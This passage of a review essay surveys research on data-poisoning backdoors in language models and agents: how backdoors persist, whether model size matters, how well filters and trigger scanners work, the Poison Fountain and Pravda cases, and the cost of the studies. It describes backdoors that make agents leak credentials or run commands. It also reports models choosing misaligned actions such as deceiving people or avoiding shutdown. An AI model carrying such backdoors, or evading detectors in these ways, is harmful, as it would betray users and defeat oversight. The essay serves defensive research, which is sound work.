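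The main experiments also don't test whether more clean data would dilute the poison. Models of every size trained on 100 billion tokens, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, so the results can't show whether the largest agent would have been as vulnerable if its clean data had grown with its size.

The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest agent. That is possible, but they are extrapolating from three fairly small models and a high poisoning rate. Runs of the two smaller models also varied widely. With the naturally occurring trigger, the final success rate ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% in the smallest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% in the middle one, compared with 87.9% to 96.7% in the largest.

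### Agents with backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Other work starts with an agent that already has a strong backdoor and tests whether the backdoor survives further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters to leak a user's credentials when they met a trigger, and all three did so every time. The team then trained the models further on clean programming tasks, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might.

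After 3,000 updates of clean SFT, the success rate had dropped from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, and each one-point change is a single prompt out of 100. In a variant of the test with the trigger early in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. *Kerkoporta* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning left backdoors in coding agents essentially unchanged.

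These results agree with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that reinforcement learning does little to remove a backdoor, though Zhan and colleagues ran only 150 steps of it. The models' different starting points may explain why SFT sharply reduced the success rate in the coding models but raised it in the models poisoned during pretraining. The coding models could already act as agents when the team planted the backdoor, so it showed at full strength from the start and SFT could only weaken it. In the models poisoned during pretraining, SFT may have weakened the backdoor while also teaching the format that made it visible.

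A drop to 7% or 8% is a large improvement, but that rate is still unsafe for an agent that frequently handles credentials. More training on the same clean data could lower the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model, but it did not eliminate the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues show that later training can also change a backdoor instead of removing it. They planted backdoors in an agent with 8 billion parameters, then imitated a defender who doesn't know the trigger and tries to overwrite the backdoor by fine-tuning the agent on a second one. Across 115 experiments, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, fully or partly. In the most common failure, the original trigger still worked but set off the action the defender had planted.

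When the team then trained away the defender's backdoor, nearly all of the original backdoors that had survived stopped working too. But in a model the researchers examined internally, the original trigger still left traces in the middle layers, even though the agent behaved normally. A success rate of zero therefore shows that the behaviour has gone, but the model may still respond to the trigger internally. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when their trigger for harmful requests made answers incoherent but not more harmful.

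### Lasting effects of text that was not an attack

*Alignment Pretraining*, a study from outside security research, tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it plays the role of one. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, roughly 1% of the data was extra documents about AI. The team then gave each model scenarios in which it could choose a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

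The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI systems. Much of this difference remained after SFT and DPO. When the prompt told the resulting models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

Extra documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the base model's rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that training on more examples of bad behaviour early on may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only late in the base model's training, some of the increase remained after post-training.

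An attacker trying to make a model worse in general could thus make it slightly better. The experiment used ten times the highest poisoning rate in the agent study. The team also trained only one model in each condition, so the smaller differences may be noise. The drop from 34% to 9% is much less likely to be noise. Ordinary prose in the pretraining data can evidently influence a finished assistant without a trigger.

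### The disagreement about model size

The table sets out the main comparisons of persistence in models of different sizes.

| Study | How the team planted the behaviour | Planted behaviour | Later training | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure code or a hostile reply, with a trigger | SFT, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Larger models kept more |
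| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Four behaviours, three with a trigger | SFT, DPO | Clear increase for one behaviour only |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Running a command, with a trigger | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Higher final success in larger models |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference for a company, no trigger | SFT | Larger models kept less |
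| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Leaking credentials, with a trigger | SFT, reinforcement learning | No steady trend |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning. At the highest poisoning rate, the base models had all shifted by about the same amount, so the smaller effect in the larger models after fine-tuning must mean that fine-tuning removed more of it. The agent study reports the final success rate, which also depends on how well the model originally learned the backdoor.

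The base models in that study couldn't show the backdoor properly, so we can't calculate how much of it SFT removed, but we can compare the later stages. With the naturally occurring trigger, the attack's success rate after reinforcement learning was 92% of its level after SFT in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and 101% in the largest. These shares were similar even though the attack worked far more often in some models than in others. Larger models may mainly be better at learning such backdoors, rather than much slower to forget them.

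The behaviours differ as well. Clean post-training data is very unlikely to contain a trigger, but it includes many answers to ordinary questions, which could make a model's comparisons between companies more neutral. This can't be the whole explanation, because the planted preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiments survived both SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Another possible explanation is the variety of the poison. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model would have read each of their 40 short texts roughly 26,000 times, and the smallest about 1,300 times. The prose in the agent study came from a much more varied set of documents. Heavy repetition may tie a model's preference to a particular kind of wording and so make that preference easier to remove, which would affect the larger models most, but nobody has tested this.

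Variety might also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about prose. Prose was by far the more persistent format in the agents, whereas removing the question-and-answer labels made the poison less persistent in Graf and colleagues' two largest models. But the unlabelled texts were still questions followed by answers and did not state a rule about how an AI system behaves, so they are quite different from the agents' prose, although both lack chat labels.

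The effect of post-training is harder to assess. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on chat and safety data, while the other team trained agents to use a command line. Each team used the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning at every model size. The same rate may barely change a model of one size but considerably change a model of another, so some of the apparent effect of model size could come from the learning rate.

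The trend in Zhan and colleagues' results is also hard to interpret, because their 30-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer family than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Measured by the parameters used per token, it is no larger than the smallest model in the study.

*Alignment Pretraining* cites 2025 work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that tendencies from pretraining become harder to train away as models and their datasets grow. If that holds for poison, Graf and colleagues' result would be the exception. But their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters and the agent study's smallest had 600 million, so the model sizes in the two studies barely overlap. To settle this, someone would have to plant a preference and a backdoor in the same set of models, with equally varied poison, and measure both before and after the same post-training.

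## Finding poison: tests of defences and reported cases

A developer who can't keep poison off the web can look for it in the training data and in the finished model. Souly and colleagues think this gives defenders an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects anything. They left testing filters and backdoor detectors to future work.

### What a fixed count demands of a filter

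If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents that reach it, an attacker who wants 250 to remain must get 250 / (1 − r) to the filter. The last column of the table applies this to website comments, using Graf and colleagues' estimate that about 4% of them survive a standard pipeline. It assumes that the poison filter works independently of the rest of the pipeline.

| Share of poison caught | Poisoned documents that must reach the filter | Comments the attacker must plant |
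|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 6,300 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 63,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 630,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6.3 million |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. That is right if the attacker can plant tens of thousands of documents, but a weaker filter could stop someone who can plant only a few hundred. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents at every model size. To leave only 100, a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents or 90% of 1,000.

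Filters also discard good documents by mistake. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion documents discards a million good ones. A developer can easily do without them. The Olmo 3 team, for example, kept only about one web document in eighty.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether an attack has happened. If 250 of the billion documents are poisoned and the filter catches 99% of them, only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in four million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about text that a chatbot looks up before answering and recommends treating alerts as candidates for further checks.

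### Filters tested on poisoned examples

Ordinary curation does little to separate poisoned text from clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran examples from three published attacks, along with their clean originals, through its reconstructed pipelines. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

Checking whether the content is correct might work better, but it is hard to automate. In the same study, six language models checked the output of a data-poisoning service for errors, using the same criteria as human reviewers. Their agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

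Filters for suspicious examples have also done badly on fine-tuning data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two, allowing each to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples. One flagged inputs that a small language model predicted poorly, and the other flagged answers on which the poisoned model still had a high training loss. Both caught few poisoned examples, because the poison was generally easier to predict than the clean data.

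On two of the three tasks, the second filter had an AUROC of 0.000. AUROC is the probability that a filter rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so this filter rated practically all the poison as less suspicious than the clean data. Its scores separated the two almost perfectly, but to use them, a defender would have had to know in advance whether poison would score high or low.

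*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that rated each example's quality. Most configurations caught no poison. The best missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1. *Phantom Transfer* tested 11 data-level defences against its own attack, and none stopped it consistently, even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked.

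*TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with captioned images. It looks for patterns shared by many examples, on the reasoning that poisoned examples must push a model in the same direction to have an effect. It works without an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and it suppressed various attacks in tests of 19 configurations. But it also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison.

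These results are little evidence of how well defences would find a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion. The BenchDoor test, for example, compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The documents that planted the gibberish backdoor should be easier to detect than most poisoned documents, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. Fluent prose that states a rule for an agent has far fewer unusual features for a filter to detect.

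### Microsoft's search for triggers

A developer can also examine the finished model, but cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token strings. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. The scanner requires the model's files, but not a clean model for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

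The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects outputs under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples at this point, trigger included. The software picks out strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then gives each candidate x a score,

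L(x) = average over test prompts of (γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, a pattern the team had found with real triggers. L_ent is low when the candidate makes the model's output unusually predictable, and L_div is low when it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

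The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. On 12 models based on Llama-3.1-8B, its detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

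The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many of the models also responded to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, far too high for screening a large public collection of models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the method works best on fixed responses and can't examine a model available only through an API. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

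For pretraining, the main uncertainty is whether the model has memorized the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. A model that saw 250 poisoned web documents among 260 billion tokens may not reproduce any of them, and the markers that draw out fine-tuning conversations may not work for web text.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this approach. Its researchers sampled 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This was a hard case, because the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. The researchers also used only one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft used 510.

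### When a candidate trigger is a false alarm

A string that makes a model misbehave isn't necessarily a planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to backdoor about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or clean version of the model.

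Their simplest method was also the most successful: they inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added it to the list themselves, so the test measured only how well a defender could recognize the trigger after coming across it, which is easier than finding it. Three methods that constructed candidate triggers by optimization never recovered the real one. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has been poisoned.

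The ranking can also be meaningless. In one test of a poisoned Qwen model, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the input and the parameters involved in the normal behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Planted triggers usually weakened it more, so filtering by this measure removed most of the false candidates.

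They also found a possible warning sign in ordinary testing. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10% in some poisoned models, while average scores across four tests changed little. But the team measured this shift against a clean model otherwise trained the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

### Looking for poison that has no trigger string

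In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short verse. They assumed the auditor could query both the fine-tuned model and the original, see next-token probabilities, and choose from a list of 141 tasks that included the poisoned one.

Their method first finds the three tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. Among 108 poisoned Llama models, it identified the right task in 56. Many of the other 52 attacks had barely worked. Where the attacker's content appeared at least 60% of the time, the method was right in 45 of 53 cases. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

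Searching more tasks made the results worse, because harmless repeated phrases had many more chances to look suspicious. When the team ran the second step on all 141 tasks, that step flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

More varied clean data also made the poison harder to find. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the models with the same 30 poisoned examples but with clean data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Most of the attacks still worked, but the method identified the right task in at most two of the 12 models, down from eight. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight.

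The comparison depends on an original model without the poison. If the poison is in the pretraining data, both the original and fine-tuned models will have learned from it, so comparing them may reveal much less.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for a backdoor in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, to study language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with near-perfect F1 scores.

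The researchers already had the trigger, though, so they could compare prompts with and without it, which a defender usually can't do. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier probes of backdoored models, which were accurate but needed prompts that set off the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* found that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing some other features suppressed the switch, so this kind of analysis may be more useful for repairing a model with a known backdoor than for discovering an unknown one.

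A developer can also limit the damage without finding the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting its permissions, and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. They don't protect against false claims or planted preferences, which can cause harm in an ordinary answer.

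### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025, is the best-documented attempt to poison language models outside a laboratory. Website owners who want to sabotage AI training can forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which generates new faulty text and code each time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran some of this material through the filtering pipelines.

The campaign seems to depend heavily on one developer, who created its Reddit community in February 2026 and had announced 11 new versions of the generator by June. The developer wrote 53.6% of the community's posts with a known author. About 40% of the discussion threads contained a claim that the service worked, and 16% contained some scepticism.

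Common Crawl captured 14 Poison Fountain pages between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own address. The researchers also checked a site run by someone else and found no record of it in the archive. Ten of the pages contained code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 filters. However, StarCoder2's pipeline takes its code from software repositories, so someone would have to upload the code to one before it could reach such a dataset.

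Fourteen pages are very few in an archive that adds about 2 billion pages in one crawl. The 250-document result doesn't apply directly, because those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain produces many unrelated errors. General damage of this kind seems to depend on the percentage of poisoned data.

Commercial crawlers may have collected much more, but AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch. The researchers didn't train a model on the output, so their measurements don't show whether Poison Fountain has affected any deployed model.

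### The Pravda network and text retrieved at answer time

The heise article connected the 250-document result with Russia's "Pravda" network of websites. A chatbot might repeat the network's claims because it learned them in training or because it found them in a web search while preparing its answer. A search adds the false text to the prompt without changing the model's parameters, so the operator can stop the problem by excluding the site from search results. A claim learned in training can persist after the page is gone.

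Researchers can't distinguish between these causes with an audit that only counts false answers. Repeating the questions with search turned off would help, since any remaining false claims would have to come from the model itself. Even then, the model might have learned a claim from other sites that repeated it, or guessed wrongly because it had seen little reliable text on the subject. To attribute the answer to the network, researchers would need access to the training data or a comparable model trained without the network's pages.

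Defences also differ for text retrieved at answer time, because the developer can inspect the handful of documents behind a particular answer. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* looks for words that recur across those documents and strongly influence the answer. It is less sensitive when only a few of the documents are poisoned, and it can't determine whether the claim those documents share is true.

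## What the developer's and the government institute's resources added

The company that trained a model is often the only organisation that can check the training data, and a leading developer has far more computing power than most universities. But the researchers' affiliations don't fit a history in which academics raised the alarm about poisoning in 2023 and a developer and a government institute confirmed it in 2025.

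### Who did the work

Company researchers were already the majority in the 2023 audit by Carlini and colleagues. Of its nine authors, five worked at Google or Google DeepMind, one at the chipmaker NVIDIA, one at the AI security firm Robust Intelligence and only two at a university, ETH Zurich. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the 2024 pretraining study, came from Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, and both lead authors listed Meta as an affiliation alongside their university.

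Some researchers worked on several of these studies. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the audit and the 2024 study at Google DeepMind, then the 2025 study and the agent study at Anthropic. Javier Rando, a lead author in 2024, had joined Anthropic by 2025, and Matthew Jagielski and Yiming Zhang had joined by 2026. Part of Anthropic's contribution was therefore expertise that these researchers had built up elsewhere. The gibberish backdoor in the 72 models came from the 2024 study.

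The 2025 study had 13 authors, six from the Alan Turing Institute, four from the UK AI Security Institute and three from Anthropic. According to the paper, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the core hypothesis. Rando designed and ran the pretraining from scratch, with advice from Carlini and Erik Jones. Alexandra Souly of the AI Security Institute did most of the work on Pythia and on fine-tuning. Four others at the Turing Institute helped with design and analysis and ran experiments for the appendices. Davies and Robert Kirk, also of the AI Security Institute, led the project.

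The idea came from the publicly funded side, and Anthropic's researchers tested it at a larger scale. The public side also had its own computers. The team used Baskerville, a publicly funded machine at the University of Birmingham, for the Pythia models. It also thanks Isambard-AI, a national research computer at the University of Bristol, without specifying which experiments ran there. The acknowledgements don't include a computer for the early experiments by Chapman and Davies or for the 72 models, which presumably ran on Anthropic's hardware.

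Neither the Pythia experiment nor the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment needed a developer's private resources. Training Pythia for 300 steps from its halfway checkpoint takes less than 1/200 of the computing used to reach that checkpoint. The GPT-3.5-Turbo fine-tuning used a service that OpenAI sells to the public.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* falls somewhere between academic and company research. Four of its eight authors belonged to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers to work with the company's staff, and the other four were Anthropic employees. Three of the fellows were from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and University College London, and the fourth was from the company Deeptune. The two lead fellows built the training pipelines and ran the main experiments, and three of the Anthropic employees were joint advisers.

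### How much computing the studies took

The table roughly estimates each study's pretraining compute from the published model and dataset sizes, assuming six operations per parameter per training token. These estimates don't come from the papers. They exclude clean comparison models and, for the agent study, the additional runs with less poison.

| Study | Largest run | Operations for that run | Poisoned models | Operations for all of them |
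|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | 4 × 10^20 | 75 | 8 × 10^21 |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | 36 | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 | 35 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | 72 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

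By this estimate, the 72 models took about four times as much computing as the 2024 study, and the largest run took about five times as much as that study's largest. The increase is substantial but hardly puts the research on a different scale. The difference from Graf and colleagues' work is much larger, at about 50 times for the largest run.

Graf and colleagues' paper also allows a rough cost estimate. Their largest run took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 chips. If each node had eight chips, the usual number, that is about 290 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, one of the 13-billion-parameter models would take about 14,000 chip-hours and all 72 models about 180,000. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the nine-hour run would cost under $900 and the 72 models a little over half a million dollars. Few university groups could spend that on one experiment, but it is a small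 sum for a leading developer.

The study is harder to compare with a current frontier model, because leading developers don't publish parameter and token counts. Training Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens took an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about 25 times the total for the study's 72 models. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a compute-optimal model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens. Training it would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations, about 1,600 times as many as one of the study's 13-billion-parameter runs. All 72 runs together used less than 1% of that amount, and today's largest runs probably use even more than the 500-billion-parameter model would.

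Anthropic's runs were only briefly the largest with planted backdoors. At 2 trillion tokens, Gaperon's 24-billion-parameter run alone would have taken slightly more computing than all 72 models in Anthropic's study combined. But Gaperon used only one amount of poison, whereas Anthropic funded a controlled comparison with three poison counts and three repetitions of every setting.

### Which claims depended on the large runs

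The table separates what the 72 models established from what other work had shown or has since tested.

| Claim | Evidence from other studies | What the 72 models added |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can get text or images into a training set | Carlini and colleagues measured the opportunity for image datasets and Wikipedia; Graf and colleagues simulated it for comments | Nothing |
| A few hundred examples can plant a backdoor | Carlini and Terzis used 300 images; Wan and colleagues used 100 fine-tuning examples | The first evidence from pretraining language models |
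| More clean data does not stop a fixed amount of poison | Carlini and Terzis found this for image models, within limits | The same for language models, with four times as much data at each of two model sizes |
| The same number works as models and datasets grow together | None | It held from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with over 20 times as much data |
| Larger models learn more from the same poison | Bowen and colleagues generally found this when fine-tuning models of up to 72 billion parameters | Weak support |
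| A backdoor from pretraining survives post-training | Zhang and colleagues found this for some behaviours | Not tested |
| A few hundred documents can make a finished agent run a harmful command | In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 documents made the largest agent do so on 1.4% of prompts | Not tested |
| The same number works in a frontier model | None | Not tested |

Only one row of the table describes work that clearly required a large budget. The best evidence that attacks don't need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data comes from the smallest models, where an attack failed at a higher poisoning rate and succeeded at a lower one. Training all 27 models with 600 million parameters took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations in total, a third of the computing in the largest run of the 2024 study, so a university group could have made that discovery.

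Training all 54 models with 600 million or 2 billion parameters took less computing than training one model with 13 billion. Their datasets already ranged from 6 billion to 80 billion tokens. Training the remaining 18 models took about 93% of the computing and extended the evidence to models with 13 billion parameters and datasets of 260 billion tokens.

Extending the tests to larger models was useful because a result from the smallest models alone might have been peculiar to small models. Tests on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models ruled this out for the gibberish backdoor, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

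The 13-billion-parameter runs were an expensive way to study dilution. Training a 600-million-parameter model on the same 260 billion tokens would take less than a twentieth of the computing. It would also separate the effect of clean data from that of model size across the whole range of data quantities, whereas the team separated them only over a fourfold range. A group without a developer's budget could still afford this experiment.

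The untested claims matter more for the risk to deployed models. The agent study comes closest to testing a harmful behaviour from start to finish, but even with Anthropic's support, its budget was too small for frontier-scale training. Its researchers consider how persistence changes with scale the most consequential open question. They also point out that many developers now train on high-quality data late in pretraining, and nobody knows how poison fares in that phase.

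### Tests that only a developer can run

A leading developer has resources that outsiders can't easily buy, such as its own web crawl and filters, the post-training that produces its commercial models, and the models themselves. The 72-model experiment used none of these to test the attack. The agent study included post-training but relied on a public web dataset, a published model design and open-source software.

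By contrast, Graf and colleagues could follow planted text through a real developer's filters because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its whole pipeline. But they point out that an attacker can use the same published tools to work out which text would get through.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues suggested that commercial developers could deliberately plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check at the end which had survived. The extra cost would be small because the developer is already paying for the run, and one test would cover both frontier scale and realistic post-training. Researchers could also try out detection methods on the known backdoors.

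The Gaperon team, working with the AI Security Institute, did something close to this with its openly released models. No leading commercial developer appears to have published such a test. A company may not want even a harmless hidden trigger in a product that customers depend on, but it could run the test on a model it doesn't plan to release.

The largest study is also harder to reproduce than some of the smaller ones, because Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might help an attacker. Graf and colleagues and the agent team released their code, and Zhang and colleagues said they planned to release 105 model checkpoints. Withholding attack code is defensible, but because of that and the cost of the runs, outsiders largely cannot check the results for the biggest models.

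### From the study to policy reports

Anthropic and the government institute announced the finding in October 2025, and by 25 November it was in the second update to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. According to AAP's press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, one of the update's main points was that sophisticated attackers can compromise models with as few as 250 malicious documents.

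That summary omits the model sizes and doesn't mention that the planted behaviour was outputting gibberish. It also places the result beside attacks that break a finished model's safeguards, so a reader could think that 250 documents had broken the safeguards of a deployed chatbot. Anthropic had been more careful, describing its backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes.

Some members of the team were less cautious in public. The Independent quoted Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Turing Institute as saying that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Writing the articles would be easy, but their experiments did not test whether the articles would stay on Wikipedia until a developer copied the site.

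The government institute probably helped the result reach policymakers, though how much is unclear. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* names the AI Security Institute as the publisher of the 2026 edition. The author list of Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes a V. Mavroudis, presumably the same researcher who worked on the poisoning study. This overlap is no reason for suspicion, since such a report would be expected to cover the largest study of its kind, but a mention in the report series does not independently confirm the result.

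A mention in the report also does not oblige anyone to act. The report summarizes scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) credit the series with assessing risks authoritatively but criticize it for not examining technical countermeasures in depth.

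The AI Security Institute said it was publishing the study to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models, but did not specify how in its announcement. No government appears to have issued guidance that turns the finding into a concrete requirement, such as a minimum detection rate for poison filters or a test for planted backdoors before release.

### Changes in how developers screen their data

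The clearest change in practice followed the 2023 audit, which used far less computing than the 2025 study. Six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The team had found a specific weakness, knew who could fix it and supplied part of the software. The 2025 study offered no comparable remedy because it measured how much poisoned data an attack needs and did not examine a particular way of getting that data into a training set.

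In its announcement, Anthropic called for defences that work even against a small, constant number of poisoned documents, but it did not mention any change to its own data screening. The Independent asked Google and OpenAI to comment on the result, and neither appears to have published a change in its screening because of the study. Developers may have made changes without announcing them, since details of a filter can help an attacker get past it.

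The open developers provide better evidence. In July 2026, nine months after the study, Graf and colleagues reported that current pipelines still evaluated whole documents without distinguishing a page's main text from text added by visitors. They proposed giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to flag new comments. A developer would lose some good data with either method, and neither has been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

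Website software may be an easier place to start. WordPress supplied the comment section on 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so stricter posting rules in WordPress could protect many sites without any action by AI developers.
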